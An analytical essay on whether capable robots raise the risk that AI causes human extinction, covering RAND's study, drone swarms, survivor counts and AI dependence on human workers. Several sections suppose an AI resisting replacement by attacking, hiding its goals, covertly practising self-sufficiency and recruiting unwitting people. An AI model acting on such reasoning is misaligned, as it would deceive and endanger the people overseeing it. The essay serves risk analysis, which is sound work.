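Experts on one danger can't cover every danger, and other experts already specialize in autonomous weapons. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of the reports by Bengio and colleagues, is about general-purpose AI. It treats lethal autonomous weapons as a military use of narrow AI, meaning AI built for a particular task, and leaves them out because they are "covered in other fora".

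The other forums do exist. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade. A group of governmental experts meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particular kinds of arms. Since 2023, the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and a separate series of summits have also given growing attention to military uses of AI more broadly.

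Discussions of autonomous weapons mostly focus on issues other than extinction. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropic donors, finds that the largest organisations in the field concentrate on humanitarian issues. Fewer people study strategic dangers, such as faster decisions in a crisis or accidents that escalate towards nuclear war, and their work gets less funding. Still, Founders Pledge thinks autonomous weapons could contribute to human extinction in the worst cases, mainly by making other disasters, such as a war between great powers, more likely.

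People who work on AI have also tended to avoid military issues. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, the Future of Life Institute says that AI governance bodies tend to exclude these issues deliberately because that makes it easier to reach agreement. The institute also had a strong impression that parts of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, doubted that autonomous weapons were important. It had never seen anyone set out the argument for this view in detail, which makes the view hard to assess. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) says that academic worries about giving AI too much power had centred on cybersecurity, biological weapons, disinformation, fraud and a hypothetical rogue AI.

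One group asks whether an autonomous weapon can obey the laws of war, and the other asks whether an AI model will deceive its developers. Neither is clearly responsible for asking what happens if a deceptive AI gets control of the weapons, so this division of labour can leave that question unstudied.

Even if arms-control experts covered robotic weapons completely, they would address only one of the three roles robots could play. They have no reason to discuss machines that repair power lines or move samples around a laboratory, because those machines aren't weapons, but such machines could help an AI do without people.

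Some safety researchers now divide the subject by type of AI model instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on a meeting in May of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, counts models that produce robotic actions as general-purpose AI but excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Its scope therefore includes a humanoid robot run by a robot foundation model but not a self-driving truck. That's a reasonable way to divide up research, but a general-purpose AI could give orders to the truck, and research limited to one model at a time could miss the danger from the two together.

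Definitions can have a similar effect. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a way to measure artificial general intelligence, or AI with the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person. It deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch, because the goal is to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". An AI could therefore meet the definition without being able to do physical work. This is fine for measuring intelligence, but anyone who uses the arrival of AGI, so defined, as the date when extinction becomes possible has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that AI doesn't need physical abilities to cause it.

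*open questions in physical ai safety*, a 2026 forum post, places physical AI in an "awkward middle". It is too concrete and present for people who study global catastrophes, and too systemic for people who study everyday harms. The post focuses more on fleets in which every machine runs the same model and makes the same mistake at the same moment than on single robots, whose failures usually hurt few people. It doesn't claim that "a humanoid will end the world". Its concern is about accidents, so it supports the complaint that physical AI is neglected better than it supports any claim about extinction.

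### Refusing to name a method

Some researchers think that listing methods is misguided. *The problem* (2025), an introduction to the extinction threat that first appeared on MIRI's website, says that predicting the specifics of what a superintelligence would do "seems impossible today". It adds that this is no reason for optimism, because most of the goals such a system might have would be very bad for humans. People often compare this to playing chess against a grandmaster. You can't predict which moves the grandmaster will use to beat you, because that would take a grandmaster's skill, but you can be confident that you will lose.

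On this view, listing specific methods is harmful because a critic can rebut each one and conclude that the danger is gone. For example, a critic might show that microscopic machines are implausible and feel safer, even though a real superintelligence might use some other method.

In the chess comparison, though, both players start with the same pieces, so the better player nearly always wins. A grandmaster with only a king can't checkmate anyone, however bad the opponent is. An AI that at first can act only through computers and willing people is like a player with too few pieces, and capable robots would give it more. Even if we can't predict how it would use the robots, we can say that they would improve its position.

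We can also identify what an AI would need without knowing its plan. An AI that wants to survive needs electricity and working hardware, and an AI that wants to kill everyone needs some way to reach people on remote islands. *The Problem* quotes one of Anthropic's safety thresholds, for AI capable of "avoiding being shut down in the real world indefinitely". Doing so indefinitely involves replacing broken parts, whatever the AI's strategy.

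Unpredictability also can't justify naming pathogens and cyberattacks but leaving out robots. If the method is unpredictable, an author should name no methods or make clear that the ones named are only examples. And authors who stress unpredictability still tell stories when they want to be vivid. One part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, follows a fictional AI called Sable, and Vinje calls robotics a key part of the book's doom scenario.

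Critics want more detail so that the claims can be tested. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book offers parables instead of a testable theory. They are hardly neutral, since they wrote the essay for the website of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics, they say, accuse it of helping to destroy the world. Their main target is the book's account of what goals AI systems will have, but the complaint applies at least as well to the methods an AI would use. No discovery about drones, laboratories or power grids could count for or against the claim that an AI "would find some way".

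One reader replied that some arguments about AI have to rely on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. That's a fair reason to argue ahead of the evidence, but anyone who does so still needs to say what would make the danger larger or smaller.

Barnett and colleagues also expect AI systems to pass through a long middle range in which they are neither powerless nor able to take over the world. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity. The argument from unpredictability is most persuasive for an AI that is overwhelmingly superior to people. In the middle range, the outcome would depend much more on the tools available, and an AI with a million robots to direct could succeed where it would fail without them.

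Some people have specific scenarios in mind but don't share them because they don't want to spread dangerous ideas or add them to the text that companies use to train language models. This is a good reason to withhold operational details, but a much weaker reason not to mention robots at all, since decades of films have already made the idea of robots killing people familiar.

### Persuasion and probability

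One way to sort these reasons is to ask which would disappear if the audience changed but the world didn't. Suppose the writer's mother watches a documentary about drones and now finds them believable. The mom test no longer excludes them, but humanity is in as much danger as before, so credibility is a reason about persuasion. The argument from weaker assumptions is also about persuasion, at least when an author uses it to choose which premises to defend. If every reader already accepted that robots would be common, Karnofsky would not have needed to set them aside.

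If robots improve while the audience stays the same, the timing argument gets weaker, because it depends on the actual state of robotics. It is the only one of the five reasons that directly supports a low estimate of the risk that robots add, and only while robots remain clumsy or scarce. The division of labour affects who studies a danger, not how big it is. Unpredictability should make an estimate less certain, but it gives no reason to set the contribution of robots at zero.

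The two kinds of reason get mixed up when someone estimating the risk uses a text written to persuade as a source. For example, one author picks three ways AI could kill everyone because readers will find them believable. A second author copies them as a list of the main ways, and a third assigns each a probability and adds them up. The total leaves out any risk from robots, though none of the three has argued that robots are unimportant. The first author could prevent this by adding a sentence saying that the argument doesn't depend on robots but an estimate of the risk might.

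## What did RAND's extinction study find, and could robots reach the survivors it leaves?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, examines whether an AI could physically kill everyone. It is a useful test case because the researchers began by doubting this and weren't trying to win anyone over with a believable story. Vermeer proposed the project and carried it out with an engineer and a mathematician. He wrote in Scientific American that pandemics and nuclear war had seemed more real to him than AI doom. His team had also seen forecasts of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, often between 0 and 10%, and doubted that such numbers helped policymakers. They tried instead to describe in detail how an AI would kill everyone.

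The RAND team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. One good scenario would refute this, so the team looked for one. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to. A disaster that killed seven billion people and ended industrial civilisation would not refute the hypothesis if the rest lived on.

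The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a scenario that might well cause extinction doesn't count against it unless someone can show that it would. Anyone estimating the risk still has to include such scenarios, so how sure the team was about each finding matters more than whether the hypothesis held up.

### Nuclear weapons, gases and pathogens

The team examined three threats that people commonly think could end the species: nuclear war, climate change and disease.

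Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched them all. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article that quotes the study at length, reports that the team "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints".

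The team also thought ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect".

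Nobody could escape the gases' effect on the atmosphere, so an AI wouldn't need to send anything to look for survivors. Robots might do some of the factory work, and unlike human workers, they wouldn't ask what it was for. But industry can already make such gases in bulk, and an AI that misled enough people might not need robots at all.

The finding on pathogens is the least settled. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. But communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would then need "follow-up actions to reach isolated groups". The team couldn't tell whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility". A deadlier pathogen wouldn't remove their doubt, because it still wouldn't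 kill people who were never exposed to it.

According to the study, an AI would need four capabilities to cause human extinction. It would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, persuade or trick people into helping without their discovering its purpose, and keep running without humans to maintain it. The team thought the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident.

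The RAND team wrote that an AI would need "the assistance of humans or the availability of generally capable robotics" to act on the physical world, as quoted in The Sociable. The team also considered AI-controlled drones, but objected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure the AI runs on "would almost certainly shut down". The team treated capable robots as something an AI might need in order to use another weapon, and didn't examine them as a fourth threat alongside the other three.

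### How many survivors could an AI afford to miss?

The pathogen scenario has two stages, a disaster that kills most people and a search for the rest. Let N be the number of people alive at the start and p the share that the first disaster kills, so that N(1 − p) people survive it. If the second stage kills a share q of those survivors, the number left is

N(1 − p)(1 − q).

Let M be the smallest number of people from whom the species could recover. Extinction requires the number left to be below M, which means that

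q > 1 − M / (N(1 − p)).

The world has about 8.2 billion people. If the first disaster kills 99.99% of them, about 820,000 survive. Vermeer puts the minimum population at a few thousand. If the minimum is 4,000, the second stage has to kill more than 99.5% of the survivors to bring the population below it.

The exact value of M makes little difference. The second stage must kill 99.9% of the survivors if M is 1,000, and 98.8% if M is 10,000. If extinction means that no one is left, it must kill all of them. The deadliness of the first disaster matters far more, as the table shows for M = 4,000.

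| Killed by the first disaster | Survivors | Share of survivors the second stage must kill |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million | 99.995% |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million | 99.95% |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 99.5% |
| 99.999% | 82,000 | 95% |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | 51% |

In the top row, the second stage has to kill almost all the survivors, which would be one of the worst massacres in history. In the bottom row, there are only as many survivors as people in a small town, and the second stage has to kill about half of them, but they are scattered across the planet. A first disaster that spared fewer than one person in two million wouldn't need a second stage. Vermeer's phrase "nearly 100 percent lethality" could fit any row of the table, so it doesn't establish how many people machines would still have to kill.

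The formula also treats all survivors as equally easy to reach, but the first disaster would mostly kill people who live close together and leave those who were remote, sheltered or careful. A search that could find 99.5% of people picked at random might find a much smaller share of these survivors.

But the formula may also make extinction look harder than it is. It considers only the total number of survivors, and 4,000 people in one valley have much better prospects than 4,000 people in twenty villages on different continents. Suppose, as an invented example, that the 820,000 survivors live in 4,100 groups of 200. If the machines missed 40 groups, 8,000 people would be left, twice the supposed minimum, yet perhaps no group could last on its own and none would know where the others were. RAND's team made the related point that even a population large enough to recover would be "far more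 vulnerable to the next catastrophe", so a natural disaster might kill the remaining survivors.

The 99.5% figure is therefore only a rough guide to how thorough the second stage would have to be, but it's hard to see how that stage could be easy.

### Why machines might manage it

Some critics complain that RAND made capable robots a requirement when an AI could hire people instead. They have a point about the early work, and the study's own wording allows for human help. Near the end, however, human help becomes a problem because, unlike a robot, anyone the AI recruits to kill the last survivors is another survivor. The AI could try to manage with fewer than a few thousand helpers, or with helpers who would soon die anyway, but both plans depend on people continuing to cooperate after seeing what happened to everyone else.

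Robots have other advantages for reaching and killing survivors. A robot can't catch the disease that killed everyone else, so it can enter places where a human helper would die. It also won't spare a child out of pity or stop because it feels it has done enough. Isolation protects people from a pathogen only because nothing carries it to them, but some machines can cross the water, mountains and deserts that keep an infection out.

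Machines could also search repeatedly. If each search found 90% of the people still alive, three searches would reduce 820,000 survivors to 820. If each found only half, it would take eight to get below 4,000. These rates are invented, and they would probably fall after the first search, because the people who escaped it would be good at escaping the next. Still, an AI may find more survivors by repeating a mediocre search for years than by carrying out an excellent one only once.

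The survivors would struggle to fight back. Today an army can detect drones, jam them or shoot them down, but few isolated communities have an army, and after a disaster on this scale nobody would come to help. A community that has to grow or catch its own food also can't stay hidden forever.

### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

The research closest to this question is about drone swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another. Some researchers class them with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) finds "a strong case" for doing so if the swarm is armed and fully autonomous, relying on work by Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists swarms among the new destructive technologies that very rapid AI progress could bring, and foresees "vast drone armies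 with truly enormous destructive potential".

Kallenborn thinks drone swarms could do as much harm as the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but probably not as much as most of the larger nuclear weapons that came later. Those two bombs killed at least 214,000 people, which is mass destruction but very far from extinction. RAND's team doubted that even the world's whole nuclear arsenal would be enough to cause human extinction.

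Deaths per weapon may be the wrong measure for finding survivors, though. A drone can search for people, while a nuclear weapon destroys a place whether or not anyone is there. Drone swarms could therefore be more useful than nuclear weapons against the few people outside cities, even if they were much less destructive against a city.

The fullest assessment of the scale swarms could reach is *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023). Maas and colleagues examine whether lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator, could by themselves cause a global catastrophe, defined as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world within a few years at most. They conclude that most, and possibly all, of these weapons are unlikely to do so in the near term.

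Cost is one of their reasons, though not a decisive one. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has argued that small armed drones might cost $100 each. If half of them each kill one person, and delivery doubles the total cost, killing 100,000 people would cost about $40 million. Maas and colleagues compare this with estimates of $18 million to $53 million for one North Korean nuclear warhead. They judge that swarms would probably be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but not dramatically so. Some states might prefer swarms anyway, because making them doesn't require closely guarded materials such as nuclear fuel.

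Their argument that production is an obstacle is weaker now than when they wrote. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, a number the war in Ukraine has far exceeded. They also noted that people were already buying about five million consumer drones a year, and accepted that a catastrophe might become possible if all the factories making them switched to weapons.

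Drone manufacturers also face a trade-off between numbers and ability. They could perhaps make millions of tiny drones, but Maas and colleagues doubt these could do much beyond reconnaissance, because they would have too little power and range. Drones that can kill at a useful distance are bigger, and factories can't make as many of them.

They take the opposing arguments seriously. One drone might kill many people if it carried a powerful enough weapon, but the supply of that weapon would then limit how many people drones could kill. A state that expected to fight an equally strong enemy might build far more drones than anyone has so far. By 2020, the US Navy was discussing how to deal with swarms of up to a million drones. Mass production would make each drone cheaper, although Turchin suggested the price might have to fall below a dollar before swarms could kill on a global scale.

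Turchin thought drone swarms could become a catastrophic risk only if more advanced AI arrived late, drones became extremely cheap, defences fell behind, and armed forces accepted swarms as strategic offensive weapons. Even then, he didn't expect swarms to threaten humanity's existence, though they could help to bring down civilisation in a world war. He also believes that an AI can't kill everyone and then rule the planet without robots. These views are compatible, because drones may be a good way to finish an extinction that began by some more effective means.

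Even scenarios centered on drones tend to leave survivors. In Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy, for example, a war between automated drone fleets "kills almost all humans", which could describe any row of the table of survivors.

Swarms have improved since 2023 but remain an unfinished technology. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (November 2026) says that swarming is not yet "a fully mature class of technology", although interest is growing and developers report progress. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points to the AI-coordinated swarms now maturing in Ukraine, but suggests that terrorist groups might still care more about their local aims than about causing a catastrophe. That offers some reassurance about terrorists, but it doesn't apply to an AI that wants everyone dead or to the rare group that shares its aim.

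### What would get in the way

Maas and colleagues ask whether drones could kill a great many people in a world that is otherwise working normally. They don't consider drones used after another disaster, where some of the obstacles they identify apply more than others.

To reduce 820,000 survivors to fewer than 4,000, machines would have to kill about 816,000 people, which is below Maas and colleagues' threshold of one million deaths for a global catastrophe. At Aguirre's estimate of $400 per death, this would cost about $330 million. But his estimate was for an attack on the scale of Hiroshima, where the victims were close together. The survivors of a pandemic would have about 150 million square kilometres of land to live on, or about 180 square kilometres each. Most of the cost would come from finding and reaching them, so the number of weapons matters less.

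Range and energy therefore matter more than they would in a city. A small, cheap drone can't cross an ocean to check an island. A machine that can is larger and more expensive, and it needs fuel or electricity to return unless the AI is willing to lose it. An AI could place machines around the world in advance, but it would then have to keep them charged and working while the power grid failed.

Wear on the machines is just as serious a problem. If a search takes eight rounds, the machines must still work in the eighth, when the people who used to make spare parts are dead. RAND's requirement that an AI carry on without human maintainers is hardest to meet at that stage. A drone fleet that lasts a month can make only one hurried search, so the calculation about repeated searches no longer applies.

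The AI would also need to acquire its machines without alarming anyone. Maas and colleagues doubt that a terrorist group could prepare a global drone attack undetected, and an AI working in secret would face the same difficulty. But armies and companies build robots openly, and a later RAND paper raises the possibility that millions of robots will be "a software update away" from serving hostile AI. In that case, the robots could be built for ordinary commercial reasons, and the warning signs would be in the software.

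Defences would be strongest before the first disaster, so an AI would have reason to keep its machines out of the fighting until later. Afterwards, survivors could do little except hide, move and learn from what happened to their neighbours, though some would do this well. The AI would have to miss fewer than 4,000 of 820,000 people, so it would fail if even one in 200 stayed hidden and those who did could find each other.

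Smith's judgement in Noahpinion that it would be "fairly hard" to hunt people down with an army of robots fits these obstacles. But he was comparing ways to destroy humanity from the start, when robots or engineered viruses would each face eight billion people. Once a virus has spread as far as it can, the people left are those it didn't reach, and it is no longer the easier way to kill them. Smith also doesn't treat the difficulty as permanent. He thinks AI will probably get smart enough to get around any physical safeguards against robots, and he wants somebody to start working out how society could protect itself.

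On this evidence, machines that ran for only a few weeks would be very unlikely to find 99.5% of the survivors, even if there were a great many machines. But none of the obstacles that Maas and colleagues describe would clearly stop machines that could repair and replace one another for decades. So whether robots could turn a catastrophe into extinction depends more on how long an AI could keep them running than on how deadly a single swarm is.

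### Would an AI need to kill so many people?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that informs the public about threats to humanity, thinks RAND's team used the wrong threshold. It argues that an AI seeking power would only have to defeat people, which takes far fewer deaths than exterminating them. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and led the country to surrender. In the pathogen scenario, 99.99% of people die at the start, and extinction still requires killing the survivors. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time.

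The Observatory also objects that RAND's team gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. The team recognised that "a capable adversarial actor might choose to employ multiple methods together" and noted, for example, that a pathogen wouldn't have to be as lethal if nuclear weapons followed it. But the team was still combining the same three threats. Robots would be an obvious addition, because they could search for survivors, which a pathogen can't do.

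One reader answered the Observatory by pointing out that RAND had deliberately chosen a limited question and wasn't trying to reassure anyone about nuclear war. Vermeer says in Scientific American that the collapse of society wasn't enough for his team, which was interested only in "a complete wipeout of our species". The reader's defence is fair, since a study of whether AI could kill everyone isn't wrong just because it didn't examine another bad outcome.

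It's a weaker defence for people who use the narrow answer to settle the broader question. Vermeer comes close to doing this when he argues against halting AI development on the grounds that people value its benefits and the catastrophe is "highly uncertain". Much of the case for halting it concerns loss of control, which his team didn't study. The word "doom" also causes confusion. Axios lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, alongside Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%. A catastrophic outcome might leave most people alive, so RAND's finding about survivors wouldn't count against Amodei's figure.

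But the Rotterdam example has a weakness, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and stayed to occupy the country. An AI that could destroy a city but had no forces on the ground might frighten people into obeying. It would still need robots, or people who had changed sides, to disarm and watch the population and deal with anyone who refused to obey. Maas and colleagues say researchers have hardly explored the possible use of autonomous weapons for mass repression and genocide. An AI in power might have more use for drones for these purposes than for a surprise attack on the whole world.

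Control would also make extinction easier. The AI would know where most people lived, could stop them from preparing a refuge, and could take its time building its machines. Far fewer people would then survive the first stage, but some probably would. In the occupied Netherlands, the Germans had detailed population registers and the help of Dutch officials, and they murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. Many of the survivors lived because other people hid them. An AI with enough robots wouldn't have to rely on policemen who might let people escape, but it would still have to find those in hiding.

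## Could an AI act, and keep itself running, without human workers?

An AI's dependence on people protects humanity because people can refuse to carry out its plans and because the AI can't safely kill those who maintain it. Robots could remove both protections, which is probably the strongest reason to include robots in an estimate of extinction risk.

### Persuading, paying and deceiving people

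Refusal gives more protection when a plan needs more people and when those people know more about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each helper independently has a 5% chance of going to the police. A plan that needs 50 people then has about an 8% chance of staying secret (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08), and one that needs 100 has less than a 1% chance. But if each helper sees only a harmless errand and has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the 50-person plan has about a 95% chance of staying secret.

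A lawsuit against Google, described in *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026), is a common example in this debate. The father of Jonathan Gavalas alleges that the chatbot Gemini guided his son on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport. Gavalas allegedly believed that Gemini was conscious and trapped in a warehouse. The suit says he went to the area in September 2025, armed with knives, to intercept a truck that never appeared. He killed himself a few days later.

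In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google replied that Gemini had made clear that it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. In May 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that product liability claims are not suited to a chatbot's changing outputs (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

The Physical AI Safety Institute uses the case to illustrate a "human bottleneck". Gavalas gave up waiting and went home, and the institute argues that an AI with a robot body would not have faced that obstacle. But according to the suit, Gavalas didn't refuse. He went to the place and waited, but there was no truck, and a robot wouldn't have found one either. If the allegations are true, the case is better evidence that a chatbot can get a vulnerable person to act than that people will stop it. It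 also suggests that such help would be unreliable for any plan that takes skill or patience.

An AI may do better by paying people than by persuading them. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that fairly simple AI agents can already commit physical crimes without advanced robotics, by hiring people online. An agent can split a job into errands, and the people who run them may not know they are taking part in a crime. Krook's concern is partly legal, because unwitting workers lack criminal intent and the AI can't have any.

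AI agents can already hire people through RentAHuman, a marketplace built for that purpose and examined in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). The site launched in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. By July, more than 776,000 people had signed up, according to the platform's own figures in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Software can hire through the site automatically, whereas criminals usually have to find accomplices through personal networks or hidden forums, which limits how many they can recruit and how fast.

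The amount of actual work seems much smaller. JURIST's commentator, for one, signed up mostly out of curiosity. In February Semafor reported just over 11,000 job ads, or about one for every 49 registered workers. The jobs included counting pigeons and playing exhibition badminton. Krook found an ad asking someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man outside a Barcelona club, and notes that some users call the site a scam. RentAHuman shows that an AI can hire strangers for errands, but it is weak evidence that an AI could staff a secret laboratory.

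### Soldiers who can refuse

The power to refuse should matter most in an army, because soldiers ordered to commit a massacre know what they are being told to do. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to seize a country. People who seize power have always needed others to obey them, and soldiers sometimes won't. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Robot soldiers that obeyed a single leader would remove this check.

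Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, extends the point to whole societies. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. A fully automated economy would need nobody to build its weapons and fewer and fewer people to use them. Binder compares the result to a state that is funded by oil and can ignore its people.

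These arguments are mainly about human rulers, but an AI that ruled through human soldiers would also depend on their obedience. Soldiers and police have taken part in many genocides, so history offers only limited reassurance that they would refuse. But an order to kill everyone would include the soldiers' own children, and it's hard to imagine soldiers who understood such an order carrying it out to the end. An AI might still trick an army into starting a terrible war.

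### Power, repair, chips and mines

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes testing self-sufficiency by asking whether AI systems and their machines could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Electricity would probably be the first problem. Power stations need staff, and many need regular deliveries of fuel. Data centres also need cooling. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* quotes the American government's AI plan, which lists electricians and advanced cooling technicians among the workers who will build, operate and maintain the infrastructure for AI. An AI with its own solar panels and batteries could do without the public grid for a while, but these also wear out.

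In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compares the repairs an AI would need to the way a living body constantly repairs itself. An AI using today's kind of hardware would need swarms of robots to maintain its power supply, its chips and the buildings around them. The robots would need repairs too, so some would have to maintain the others.

Chips would last longer than an untended power station, but they are much harder to replace. AI Impacts estimates that the processors that run AI last about five to seven years. dnhkng writes in *The Silicon Leash* that a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, that it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers, and that a factory using those machines costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build. An AI that started a new factory on the day the last human died could therefore lose most of its old chips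 before it made any new ones, unless it built much faster than people do. It could try to run the existing factories instead, but it would need to know how to operate them.

That knowledge may not be written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know quirks of particular machines that no textbook covers. Cotra replies that AI companies will have trained their systems on such knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by experiment.

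The supply chain begins with mines and refineries. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra mentions the high-purity quartz used in silicon wafers, and data centres need many other materials. According to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), data centres could account for more than a tenth of world demand for gallium, and China controls 80–90% of the refining of silicon, gallium and rare earths. Lee worries about distance, because if a mine in Chile supplies a necessary material, a worker who can do the last 1% of the job must be in Chile.

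Binder points out that mining makes up only about 1% of economic output, so even a large increase in its cost would hardly slow an automated economy. This is a good answer to the worry that minerals will become expensive, but it doesn't apply if an AI's robots can't do some essential mining job, because the AI couldn't buy that labour at any price. An AI might avoid mining for some years by collecting the copper and electronics that eight billion people had left behind, though this too would take a lot of robots.

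### Would killing everyone doom the AI?

Because of these dependencies, AI Impacts expects that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would doom itself. Good robot hands wouldn't be enough to save it, because making chips also takes skills that most people lack. The AI would have to practise every necessary skill beforehand or risk its survival on skills it had never tested. People would probably notice if it practised by running its own power grid, even though they may not be able to tell whether it is lying about its goals.

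In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Turchin lists five properties that would make a replacement for human workers useful to an AI. It should stay hidden until the end, kill everyone too quickly for them to hit back, run without people, be fast to build, and make the AI more intelligent so that rival systems don't catch up. Microscopic self-copying machines would meet all five criteria. Ordinary robots would be hard to hide, and people would see the factories and attack them before they were finished.

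In his own scenario with ordinary robots, he tries to solve this by having the AI rule one country through human puppets and build underground. But he also thinks the robot economy would have to grow as large as the whole world's, and he admits that hiding it could be difficult, which seems an understatement. He also mentions a more plausible possibility, a takeover in a world where every household already owns a robot. The AI would not have to hide the robots, because people would have built them for their own reasons. Similarly, if chipmakers pay an AI to run their factories, it can practice operating without humans while appearing to do its normal work.

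An AI also might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts accepts this but thinks it weakens the reason to expect an attack, because the usual argument is that an AI would kill people to protect its long-term goals, and those goals need somebody to pursue them. This is right about an AI that seeks power. But an AI carrying out a murderous person's wishes doesn't need plans for afterwards, and an AI can overestimate its own abilities. Even an AI that badly wants to survive might attack despite poor odds if it expects its developers to replace it next month, because a 10% chance of lasting without humans is better than no chance.

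An AI could instead keep some people alive and force them to work. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and coercing that many across rival countries would amount to ruling much of the world. She expects the number to fall as automation spreads, and thinks that if an AI needed only a few thousand workers, it might find that many willing defectors. But humanity isn't extinct while the workers are alive. Coercion could give an AI time to build robots, but it would still need those robots before it could kill the workers.

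One commenter complains that AI Impacts misses obvious partial solutions because it never tries to think like an AI that wants to solve these problems. For instance, an AI could store spare chips before it attacked, or run fewer copies of itself afterwards. Such measures could stretch five years into ten or more, but the extra time would help only if the AI had some way of using it.

Capable robots may also arrive before any AI is able to kill everyone. One participant in an online discussion expects this in most possible futures, partly because killing more than 99% of people seems so hard. If that is right, AI will no longer depend on human workers by the time it could cause extinction, so people can't count on that dependence for protection.

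### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. In *Self-sufficient AI* she adds that it might happen within five. Lee thinks the chance of this happening within 20 years is below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there's a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

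Lee's main evidence is that machines spread slowly even after they work. About six years before the conversation, he wrote about a small delivery robot that drove around a university campus and seemed ready to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Self-driving cars also took much longer than predicted. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

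They also disagree about what is holding robots back. Cotra suspects it's mostly their "brains", which are improving quickly, and thinks better software could make existing bodies far more useful. Binder agrees and notes that people who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a simple two-pronged hook. Lee worries more about the bodies. A human hand is full of touch sensors and heals when it's cut, while a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week. Binder's example doesn't really address Lee's concern, because the person wearing the hook has a body that can work for decades.

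But Lee accepts that having more robots can partly make up for their lower quality. If reliable robots with clumsy hands were cheap enough, people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. He also thinks it could become possible for an AI to make all of a society's important decisions, and for people with cameras and earpieces to carry them out, a decade or more before robots can do everything. He doubts that people would put up with this.

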